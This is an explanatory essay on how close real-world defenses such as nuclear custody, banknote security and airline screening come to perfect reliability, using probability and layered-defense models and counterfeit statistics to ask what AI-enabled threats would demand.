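# When real-world defenses come close to perfect, and whether AI-enabled threats allow it

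## What it means for a defense to be nearly perfect

In security, a defense is anything that keeps people from doing what its operator forbids, such as a lock, a passport check, or a spam filter. Most defenses sometimes fail. Shoplifters and fraudsters succeed every day, and shops and banks budget for the losses. A few defenses seem to have done far better, even against people who worked hard to beat them. A defense is nearly perfect when successful attacks are so rare, either per attempt or in total, that one more would be notable.

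The main examples of nearly perfect defenses are those protecting nuclear weapons, banknotes and airliner cockpits. States that own nuclear weapons keep them under guard, with rules and devices meant to stop anyone from taking or firing one without permission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that, as far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever had a nuclear weapon.

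Central banks print modern banknotes with features that ordinary printers reproduce badly, such as raised ink and watermarks, so shopkeepers and machines can recognize a fake. Forgers keep trying, and some fakes circulate, but fakes make up a very small share of the notes in use.

On September 11, 2001, hijackers entered the cockpits of four airliners and took the controls. Regulators then required airlines to install reinforced cockpit doors, which pilots keep locked in flight. No group has repeated the attack since.

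### Two ways to count

An attempt is one real effort to get past a defense, such as handing a forged note over a counter. A success is an attempt that gets the attacker what the defense exists to deny, such as change for the forged note or control of an aircraft. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. Prevalence is how common successful attacks are relative to everything protected, such as the number of fakes per million genuine notes.

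The success rate per attempt can fall while prevalence rises. Suppose a city sells ten million paper train tickets a year. Forging one takes skill, so in the first year forgers try only 100 fakes, and careless inspectors accept 60 of them. The success rate is 60%, but there are only six fakes per million genuine tickets. Then somebody posts a template online. The city buys scanners that catch 99 of every 100 fakes, but forgers now try 100,000, and 1,000 get through. The success rate has fallen to 1%, while prevalence has risen almost seventeenfold, to 100 per million.

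The right measure depends on the harm. Prevalence is a fair guide if each forged ticket costs the city one fare. But when a single successful attack would be a disaster, the total number of successes matters, even if it is a tiny fraction of something large.

The success rate per attempt also depends on when attackers choose to strike, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose an attacker's chances vary from day to day and he strikes only when they reach some threshold. If he is patient enough to set the threshold close to certainty, he will make few attempts and most of them will succeed, so the rate reflects his patience as well as the strength of the defense. The rate also leaves out people who look at a defense and give up.

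### Why attackers differ from accidents

An adaptive attacker is someone who studies a defense and changes method, target or timing in response, which the causes of accidents cannot do. A lift cable wears at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it, and a crack in a wing is no more likely to appear where nobody checks. When investigators find the cause of a crash and engineers remove it, the other causes stay as they were and the accident rate falls. But a burglar who finds the front door barred tries the window, so the excellent safety records of lifts and airliners are weak guides to what a defense can achieve against people.

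Engineers usually estimate the danger of an accident with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of the events that lead to it. Analysts have applied the method to terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox object that the attacker may act on the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look hopeless. He will pick the third, so the experts will be wrong about which attack is most likely, whatever order they choose.

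Another of their examples shows that secrecy does not remove the problem. An attacker has two plans and can carry out only one. Both sides agree that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Because plan B is more likely to work, a conventional analysis would favor spending all the money on defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, he uses it, and if not, he tries A. Defending only against B leaves A unprotected and saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money saves 576,000. A defender who protects only against B has the odds of each plan right but ignores what the attacker can learn before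 choosing.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast in *Nature plays with dice*, a mathematical study of how to divide a fixed budget among sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money where it has the most effect, but against a strategic opponent it is to spread the money so that the most vulnerable site becomes less vulnerable. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the US National Academies likewise concluded that event trees, the branching probability diagrams used in such assessments, were not enough on their own to model terrorism.

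Adaptation sometimes helps the defender. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may be deterred if he expects to fail. In Brown and Cox's example, the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because 28% of the time he discovers that neither would work and does not attack. So a defense may have a good record partly because its reputation deters attackers.

### Paths, chokepoints and insiders

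LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, calls security a "negative goal". A designer can test whether Alice is able to read a file by asking her to try, and she will complain if she can't. To make sure that Lucifer cannot read it, the designer has to check every way he might, and Lucifer has no reason to report that he has found one. The defender has to block every path to the bad outcome because an attacker needs only one.

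Defense is much easier when there is a chokepoint, a step that every attacker must pass and that the defender controls. Obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb comes close to being such a step. Bostrom notes that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* credits the dependence on enriched uranium with making nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, though they still took decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

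A chokepoint is of little use unless the defender can tell what to let through. Verification means checking whether an item, person or message is genuine or permitted. A shopkeeper verifies a banknote by tilting it to see the hologram, and a website verifies a user by asking for a password. Verification works poorly against an insider, an attacker who has authorized access. A malicious guard, for example, has a real badge, and what he does with it looks like part of his job.

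### Why the question has come up about AI

The worry is that AI could give dangerous abilities to many people who now lack them. The policy researcher Helen Toner sets out the reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, enough people have bad intentions that some will try, and one success could kill thousands or millions. She thinks this much is basically right. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

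A defense that stops most attackers may not be enough if mass destruction becomes easy. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would then commit it, whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people that is over 8,000, and a defense that stopped 99% of them would still let about 80 through. He also doubts that reducing their number would help much. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new technology would need hundreds of such people to devastate civilization or just one, so he guesses that halving the group would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He leaves open whether any such technology lies ahead, but argues that if one does, states would have to prevent individual acts "with extremely high reliability".

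OpenAI has set itself a similar standard. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient for detecting and preventing harmful use, and that OpenAI needed something like "near perfection". The remark doesn't specify whether the 100,000 refers to requests or plots, which would be very different standards because a single plotter can send many requests.

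Computer criminals already make many attempts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) observes that attackers tolerate repeated failure because each attempt costs so little that a few successes pay for the rest. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can automate these attempts.

How fast abilities spread also matters. Toner points out that the cost of building an AI system with a given level of skill falls steeply once somebody has reached that level. Within a couple of years, she writes, something that took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip. Some developers publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills in October 2026.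 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can strip out the safeguards. It regards the lag as preparation time for defenders. OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls the present a "defender's window".

Toner expects any government attempt to lock dangerous abilities away indefinitely to fail, and to become more invasive as it fails. She would instead use the delay to make society harder to hurt, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment, preparing vaccines and planning recovery from cyberattacks. If that worked, each successful attack would do less damage, and prevention would not have to be so close to perfect. It is hard to say whether AI will on balance help attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently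 have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but finds many questions still open about how to tilt the balance towards safety.

### The selection problem

Nuclear custody, banknotes and cockpit doors are on the list because they succeeded, so it doesn't follow that the features they share explain their success. Anyone who looks for shared features will find some. All three protect physical objects and have governments behind them, for example.

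The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) shows in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* why studying only successes can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown rich quickly often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars inferred that this control helped. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on how far they repressed labor, compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982, and found that slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often. Studying only the successes, she writes, gives half the information needed, because it shows what the successes share but not whether the failures share it too.

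She adds that a pattern found among successes may still hold generally, and that her simple comparison could not rule out a link hidden by other factors. For defenses, the missing cases are those that had the same features and failed anyway, such as guarded vaults that thieves emptied or identity cards that forgers copied, including the holograms. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about such bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. For banknotes, someone has to decide whether a fake that fools a shopper but not a bank counts as a failure.

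### What each kind of evidence can show

Analysts can use mathematical models to calculate how reliable a defense would need to be against a given number of attempts, and how much protection a second barrier adds. The results are only as accurate as the models' assumptions, especially the assumption that barriers fail independently.

Counts of failures record real events. They are best for measuring prevalence, because a bank can record a forged note it finds, but nobody records all the fakes that shopkeepers refuse. Counts can also be very inaccurate. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined surveys of cybercrime losses, one of which put the cost of identity theft at about $47 billion for 2004. He says in IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017) that such figures might not be within a factor of 100 of the truth.

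A before-and-after comparison can show whether attacks became rarer when a defense was introduced, but it can't easily separate the defense's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, including changes in the attackers' plans.

Records with no known failure are the most impressive and perhaps the easiest to misread. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can prove a thing insecure but never secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. He mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not prove the password safe, since perhaps nobody tried to guess it. A clean record can still count against a more limited claim, such as that thieves will succeed within ten years, because that claim covers a set period that can be checked.

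Defenders can also hire people to attack them in covert tests, where the staff do not know that the attack is staged. In detection experiments, researchers mix fakes with genuine items and ask people to pick out the fakes. Both kinds of test measure the success rate per attempt directly, because the testers know exactly how many attempts took place. However, hired attackers may not resemble real ones, who may be more patient and do not have to stop when the contract ends.

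In an open public attack, designers publish how their defense works and let anyone try to break it, as cryptographers do with new encryption methods. One published break is enough to show that the defense can be broken. If many skilled people try for years and fail, that is better evidence than a record with no known breaches, because it is clear that people tried. However, someone who succeeded might have reasons to keep it secret.

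## Models of how reliable a defense must be, and how layers add up

A defense that stops 99 of every 100 attempts will probably stop all of ten attempts, but will probably let through at least one of a hundred. This assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. If r is the chance of stopping a single attempt, the defense stops all of N attempts with probability r^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − r^N. The table gives this chance for several values of r and N.

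| Chance of stopping each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A defender can also start from the risk he will accept. To keep the chance of any attempt succeeding below 10%, r^N must be at least 0.9, which requires an r of about 98.95% for ten attempts and about 99.99% for 1,000. That difference of about one percentage point means cutting failures from one in 95 attempts to one in about 9,500. In general, ten times as many attempts require a failure rate one-tenth as high. The "one in 100,000 performance" that OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke called insufficient would keep the risk below 10% for about 10,500 attempts.

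Real attempts are rarely independent, since attackers copy what worked and defenders repair what failed. No one knows r exactly, either. Suppose a new defense is equally likely to be perfect or to stop only 80% of attempts. On average it stops 90%, and the formula gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The true chance is 45%, because half the time no attempt can succeed. The other half of the time, ten attempts produce two successes on average. Shared weaknesses like this make both zero successes and several successes more likely than the formula predicts.

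### Bostrom's case for near-certain prevention

Bostrom similarly notes that when many people can each take an action on their own, the chance that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows. He expects somebody to use any easy means of mass destruction because human motives vary so much, from ideology and revenge to delusion, greed and curiosity.

How many successful attacks the world could survive depends on the weapon. In one of his scenarios, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a crude nuclear bomb, and he thinks most cities might escape. In another, the same team needs a year to produce a germ that can kill billions from a single release, and he expects civilization to last only a few years.

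Bostrom finds the usual defenses inadequate against the most dangerous technologies. Punishment will not deter everyone, and secrecy only delays the spread of a dangerous method, because other scientists will rediscover it. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for a weapon made of glass and batteries. The remaining defense is policing that catches people while they prepare, and it would have to be nearly perfect in every country to stop a germ that could kill billions.

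Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes that each power of ten is roughly equally likely to be the number of would-be attackers needed for a catastrophe. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of a range of six powers and 10% of a range of three. The same arithmetic applies to a defense that improves from 99% to 99.5%, which halves the number of successful attacks. If he is right about those odds, only much larger improvements would reduce the risk by much.

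The main objection is that prevention is not the only protection. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, the essayist argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would also be enough against an engineered pandemic. One reader replied that Bostrom means technologies that devastate civilization by default, which excludes any that masks could stop. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it doesn't show that such a technology is possible. A stronger reply, from another reader, is that people may need protection everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to use the weapon only once. The essayist thinks the outcome depends on relative costs. If a virus costs its maker $5 per infection, for example, vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents might be cheap enough to counter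 it. Cheap protection would help only if people had it before the attack, so the disagreement is partly about how fast it could reach them.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, questions Bostrom's assumption that the number of attackers is fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes people, so mass surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. A measure that raised r would then also raise N. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the size of any real effect is unknown.

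In a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a skeptic on the blog Overcoming Bias reported seeing no data series that showed small groups becoming able to do more damage. An update to the post quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who wrote in 2018 that he had found no strong trend. This is evidence against a steady historical increase, but Bostrom's argument requires only one exceptional technology.

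### How layers add up

Few single barriers stop 99.99% of attempts, so defenders usually put several in a row. Suppose the first layer stops a share p1 of attempts, the second stops a share p2 of those that get past the first, and so on up to layer k. The share that the whole defense stops is then

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pk).

Two layers that each stop half of what reaches them together let a quarter through. Stopping 99.99% takes four layers that each stop 90% of what reaches them, 14 that each stop half, or 180 that each stop 5%.

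Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, used this formula to estimate the chance that a terrorist organization could bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. They considered only attackers whom security had not deterred. They began with 21 layers listed by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, and dropped five, including hardened cockpit doors, that were irrelevant to such a bomb or that they handled separately. They then added two layers, the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion, for a total of 18.

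Twelve of the 18 layers stop 5% of attempts or less. Sniffer dogs, for example, stop 5%, and officers who watch for suspicious behavior stop 1%. The other six are intelligence (15%), the FBI and police (25%), checkpoint screening (30%), resistance by passengers (25%), defective bombs (35%) and the aircraft's strength (50%).

With these figures, about 305 of every 1,000 attackers would board with a bomb, and 213 would get past the passengers, crew and any armed officers. Their bombs would explode in 139 cases, and 69 aircraft would be lost. Together, the layers stop 93.1% of attempts. The twelve weak layers make a modest difference, since 109 aircraft would be lost without them. The 16 security measures alone would stop only about 79% of attempts. The rest of the protection comes from bombs failing to explode and aircraft surviving explosions.

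If a defense has a 93.1% chance of stopping each attempt, ten attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Stewart and Mueller estimate that risk falls by over 98% when they include deterrence, and a similar analysis of hijacking gave over 99%. The 98% figure counts would-be attackers who give up, so it is not the chance of stopping someone who goes ahead. Together, the 93.1% and 98% figures imply that deterrence dissuades about seven in ten would-be attackers.

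Most of the layer values are judgments. Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each layer works, so they chose phrases and converted them into numbers. For example, "probably not" became 25% and "almost certainly not" became 5%. The figures for faulty bombs and surviving aircraft are better supported because they draw on the record of past bombings. Other experts' estimates for checkpoint screening range from 50% to 85%, although covert testers often got hidden bombs through.

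Stewart and Mueller call their result robust because large changes in the layer values usually change the total by at most four percentage points. But even a small change in the total can greatly change how many attacks succeed. If every layer before boarding were half as effective, the total would fall to 85.6% and twice as many attacks would succeed. If all 18 layers were 50% more effective, the total would rise to 97.3%. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds would be 79% in the first case and 24% in the second. The model is good evidence that many mediocre layers can stop most attacks, but it cannot show whether the defense is nearly perfect.

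Further gains may also be expensive. Stewart and Mueller modeled the Israeli airline El Al, where officials interview every passenger and armed marshals join every flight. They estimated a 96.6% chance of stopping an attempt, or 98.3% if the interviews work especially well. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, estimated that Israel spends about ten times as much per passenger as the United States. By his estimate, copying Israel's approach would raise American spending from about $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Even at 98.3%, there would be a 16% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

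### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Stewart and Mueller think independence is mostly realistic, since a sniffer dog works the same way whether or not an air marshal is on the plane. They allow for exceptions, such as passengers who may be less willing to tackle a bomber if they know a marshal is aboard. They think these links matter little, because doubling or halving the layer values barely changes the total. That test does not cover a single event that removes several layers completely.

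Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several defenses at once. Suppose a vault has two barriers that each stop 99% of thieves. If the barriers are independent, one thief in 10,000 gets through. But if one thief in 1,000 has bribed a manager who can switch off both, about 11 in 10,000 get through. Without bribery, a third barrier that stops 99% would let through a hundredth as many thieves. If the same manager controls that barrier too, about ten in 10,000 still get through, so the defender would do better to divide the manager's powers.

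Insiders are a frequent common cause of failure because one person's access may bypass several layers. In 2016 an airport employee in Somalia handed a laptop containing a bomb to a passenger who had already passed the checkpoint. The bomb went off, but the aircraft survived. To model a similar plot in the United States, Stewart and Mueller set the effectiveness of five layers to zero, including the checkpoint and the dogs, and the chance that the attack fails fell from 93.1% to 88.3%. If intelligence, foreign partners, border officials and the police all missed the plot as well, the same formula would give about 80%. The attacker's chance of success would then have nearly tripled, from 6.9% to about 20%. It rises no further because an airport employee has no control over the other passengers or the strength of the fuselage.

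The formula also describes barriers along a single path, and attackers can look for another. Suppose a building has three entrances whose guards stop 99.9%, 99% and 80% of intruders. Intruders who chose at random would fail 93% of the time, but those who know the building will all use the third entrance and fail only 80% of the time. Better guards at the other two entrances would not stop any more of them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a related point about dangerous inventions. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, so the absence of disasters so far is weak evidence about what someone could find by searching with a good understanding of the science.

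However, avoiding one layer can make another harder to pass. In another of Stewart and Mueller's scenarios, terrorists trick an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb. Intelligence, the police and the no-fly list then stop nothing, and the overall chance that the attack fails drops to 88.6%. But the bomb needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it harder to build. If that raises the chance of a defect from 35% to 50%, the overall chance that the attack fails rises to 91.2%.

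### Deterrence and displacement

A barrier can reduce successful attacks by stopping more of the people who try and by persuading others not to try. Suppose 100 people a year attack airliners and security stops 80 of them, so 20 succeed. A new barrier raises r from 80% to 95% and deters 60 of the 100. Of the 40 who still try, two succeed. Without the deterrence, five would have succeeded, and without the improvement in r, eight would have. The two effects multiply, so a barrier of moderate strength can produce a very good record if it also deters most attackers. A defender who sees only the two successful attacks cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

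When a defender closes off one target or method, attackers may move to another, which is called displacement. Suppose 30 of the 60 people who give up on airliners attack trains instead, and half of them succeed. Successful attacks on airliners have fallen by 90%, from 20 to two, but the total for airliners and trains has fallen only from 20 to 17. The airline's figures leave out the 15 successful attacks on trains. National figures include them, but if the country already has several hundred attacks a year, 15 more may look like ordinary variation.

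Stewart and Mueller's evidence fits both deterrence and displacement. None of the 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the United States after September 11 targeted airliners in the country. They suggest that poor odds of success may help explain this, and that terrorists would most sensibly adapt by choosing other targets, which are almost unlimited. Displacement matters less when the alternatives do less harm. A group that turns to conventional explosives after failing to steal a nuclear weapon is still dangerous, but far less so.

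### What a run of failures can show

If every known attempt has failed, the number of attempts can be used to put an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make n straight failures even less likely. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 10% after 30 failed attempts and about 1% after 300.

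Very high reliability is therefore hard to demonstrate. Showing that a defense stops at least 99.99% of attempts takes about 30,000 failed attempts in a row. To be confident that the chance of any success in the next 1,000 attempts is below 10%, a defender needs about 28,000 past failed attempts by attackers as capable as the next ones.

When the number of attempts, n, is unknown, a record of no successful attacks puts no upper limit on the success rate per attempt. Stewart and Mueller take the absence of successful terrorist attacks on US airliners since 2001 as support for their low estimate of the risk, but they also report that nobody had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for several decades. Two men did board flights abroad with bombs, one in his shoes in 2001 and the other in his underwear in 2009. Counting them brings n to two. Both failed, which gives an upper bound of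 78%, so the record is consistent with the 7% success rate in the model and also with a rate of 50%.

To measure how well screening finds bombs, n should count only the bags that contained one. Using all checked bags would give a much larger number. American carriers have transported tens of billions of them since 1988, when a bomb in one brought down a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, and none has brought down an aircraft since. This shows that successful bombs are extremely rare among checked bags, but not how well screening finds bombs, because almost none of the bags contained one.

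A record with no successful attacks can also put an upper bound on how many succeed per year. After 16 years without one, the 95% upper bound is three per 16 years, or about one every five years. This bound applies to the future only if attackers remain as numerous and capable as they were.

### Why some fields favor the defender

Some reasons r differs between fields are structural. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers. Lohn does not try to say which side is ahead, and he expects AI to strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others. Many of the arguments also apply outside computing.

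Several of the defender's advantages raise r. Defenders design the environment in which the attack takes place, so they can create chokepoints or keep a dangerous system off the internet. They can observe their own networks and run powerful computers there, while an intruder has to stay inconspicuous. An attack usually takes time and several steps, each of which may expose the attacker. Defenders can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example with backups and manual controls.

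Attackers choose whom to strike, when, and what to aim for, so they can look for the lowest r among many targets. A hospital with old software may be an easier target than a bank, and a criminal who wants a ransom can choose either. Defenders have to keep their systems running and usable, which limits how often they can install fixes, and they often need several people's approval before they act. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything. One person can make a deepfake, a convincing forged video or recording, but detecting and countering deepfakes takes cooperation among many organizations.

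Other items on Lohn's list affect N. Attacks are almost always illegal and can provoke retaliation, which deters some people. But targets are easy to find, and attackers who need only one success can keep trying if failing sets them back little. Lohn points out that if AI allows more attacks in the same time, defenders must make each one less likely to succeed just to keep the number of intrusions constant. More attempts also give defenders more chances to trace the attackers and disable their equipment. A method that works once may soon stop working elsewhere, because defenders far outnumber attackers and share what they learn.

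Two more of the attackers' advantages are forms of common-cause failure. Lohn calls a vulnerability systematic when programmers repeat the same mistake in many places, for instance by copying faulty code from a popular website. He calls it systemic when many systems depend on one flawed component, as happened with Log4j, which is built into many other programs. In either case, one discovery can expose thousands of targets to attack, so their defenses do not fail independently.

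Lohn uses a thought experiment to show that an attack's success can depend heavily on whether the two sides find the same weaknesses. A superior AI defender finds and fixes a million vulnerabilities, while an inferior AI attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the two search at random, then even if each vulnerability the attacker finds has a 99.9% chance of already being fixed, there is a 63% chance that at least one still works. But if the defender finds everything the attacker can find, none of the thousand will work.

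## Counted failures: counterfeit banknotes

Central banks count the fake notes they find, so banknotes, unlike most defenses, have a long numerical record of failures. In 1865, when the United States founded the Secret Service to fight counterfeiting, an estimated one-third to one-half of its currency was fake, according to *Statement of Michael Merritt* (Merritt 2006), an agency official's testimony to the Senate. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson 2025), a paper from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, puts the present share at about one note in 80,000. Fakes have become this rare even though forgers can get genuine notes and study them for as long as they like.

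### How rare fakes are

Authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine ones, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). They withdrew 554,000 in 2024, or 18 per million, according to the Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025).

The rate peaked at 64 per million in 2009, the news agency AFP reported. The half-yearly counts in the European Central Bank's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2010) add up to 860,000 fakes for 2009. The 2009 edition mentions no significant new types of fake in the first half of that year, so forgers were spreading more copies of known ones rather than becoming more skilled. Antiņš's *Euro banknote and coin counterfeiting at historical lows* reports that the rate was still 48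 in 2014 and reached a low of 12 in 2021, during the pandemic. It then rose to 13 in 2022 and 16 in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low*.

The rate has fallen by 78% since 2009, partly because the number of fakes fell by 48% and partly because the number of genuine notes more than doubled.

Britain's count is higher and less steady. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* list 747,000 fakes in 2012, 99,000 in 2024 and 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure was the lowest in more than 30 years, according to the retailers' association Bira (2026). The Bank's *Counterfeit banknotes* puts the 2025 rate at just under 41 fakes per million notes. The Bank of Canada reports a rate of 9 per million for 2024. *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, from Canada's national police (RCMP), gives a provisional count of 42,175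 fakes found in circulation in 2025, up from 22,478 in 2024. If the number of genuine notes barely changed, Canada's rate rose to about 17 per million.

Judson's figure for the dollar, one in 80,000 or 12.5 per million, is close to the euro's 14, but she estimates how many fakes are in circulation at one moment, while the European Central Bank counts all those found in a year. Dividing the $102 million in fakes that Americans accepted in the 2023 fiscal year by the $2.3 trillion of dollar notes worldwide gives about 44 per million by value. This calculation is closer to the European method, but it leaves out nearly all fakes passed abroad.

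### How the defense works

A good security feature is hard to print but quick to check. Intaglio printing, which uses an engraved metal plate, leaves raised ink that a cashier can feel. A watermark appears when she holds the note to the light. A scanner records how a note looks from one angle, so a printed copy of a hologram stays the same when she tilts it.

The European Central Bank says that most fake euros have no security features or only very poor imitations. In the United States, nearly 90% of fakes of $20 and below are low quality, typically made on an inkjet printer or copier, and Judson thinks they pass only when nobody looks closely. People look more closely at valuable notes. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which forgers make better fakes of higher-value notes, but people increase their checking by even more, so fakes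 of both the lowest and the highest notes become rare. Fake euros show a similar pattern, with the €50 note accounting for 53% of them, the €5 note for 1.4% and the €500 note for 0.8%, although these shares also depend on how widely people use each note.

Other barriers act before a fake exists. Canada's 1986 notes carried a mark that makes commercial photocopiers refuse to copy them, and a digital watermark that does the same to most home printers and scanners. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2010), a history by Bank of Canada staff, adds that it took some time before enough machines could read the marks. A copier that refuses banknotes is a chokepoint for casual forgers, but a criminal with a printing press can avoid it.

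Machines also check notes after people have spent them. Shops deposit their takings at banks, and banks and cash companies sort the notes before reissuing them or sending them to the central bank. The Federal Reserve Banks have their own equipment for finding fakes (Atlanta Fed, 2025), and European and British authorities have procedures for testing the machines that other firms use. According to the Bank of England, sorting finds the vast majority of British fakes, often after a single use. The forger has already spent the note by then, but sorting stops it from deceiving more people and lets the authorities see what forgers have learned to copy.

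Central banks also try to replace a series of notes before forgers master it. The Bank of Canada has issued a new design about every 15 years because forgers improve as they become familiar with a design. Forgers took 13 years to start copying its 1954 series heavily. Central banks also have to withdraw the old notes, since forgers can copy the weakest design that shops still accept. In 2002 and 2003, Canadians found a spate of fakes of a series that had long been out of use.

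Police can make a large difference because a few workshops produce many of the convincing fakes. OCCRP's *Italian Police Bust Largest Ever Euro Forging Network* quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying that one Italian network made over three million fake euro notes, a quarter of all those detected since the currency began. In August 2024 police in Naples arrested a man whom Europol blamed for over 27% of the fake euros found in 2023, according to Reuters' *Forger linked to 11 million euros of fake notes arrested in Italy*. Fakes still increased in 2024 but fell by 20% in 2025, the first full year after his arrest. The timing is consistent with the arrest having helped, but doesn't prove that it did.

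Counterfeiting would be hard even for a skilled forger with no police to evade. Judson points out that forgers need presses, special inks and good paper, and then have to get rid of the notes. Someone who has accepted a batch of fakes will be wary of the person who supplied it, so forgers must keep finding new victims or middlemen. Secret Service agents told Judson that making and distributing good fakes costs a lot compared with the profits.

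### Canada's failure and recovery

Canada had faced serious counterfeiting before, in 1973, when Canadians found over 950 fake $50 notes per million genuine ones. For years afterwards shopkeepers were reluctant to take $50 notes. A more colorful series of notes reduced counterfeiting. From 1989 the Bank of Canada added a foil patch that changes from gold to green when someone tilts the note. The patch had taken 16 years and millions of dollars to develop, and it protected the higher-denomination notes for most of the 1990s.

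That success made it easier to save money. In the mid-1990s counterfeiting was low, the government was cutting spending, and debit cards seemed likely to replace much of the cash. Moxley and colleagues write that the Bank decided it might be cheaper to buy security features than to invent them. It planned its next series around an experimental material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The Bank still issued a new $10 note in January 2001, on cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves as an improvised substitute for the image the plastic would have carried.

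Forgers had by then learned to copy the foil patch. In 2001 convincing fake $100 notes appeared in shops between Windsor and Montréal, and over 60,000 eventually turned up. News reports spread the alarm, and at the peak about one Canadian retailer in ten displayed a sign refusing $100 notes. Other forgers copied the poorly protected $10 note. In 2004 there were 1,292 fake $10 notes and 601 fake $20 notes per million genuine ones. The RCMP puts the rate for all denominations together at 470 per million.

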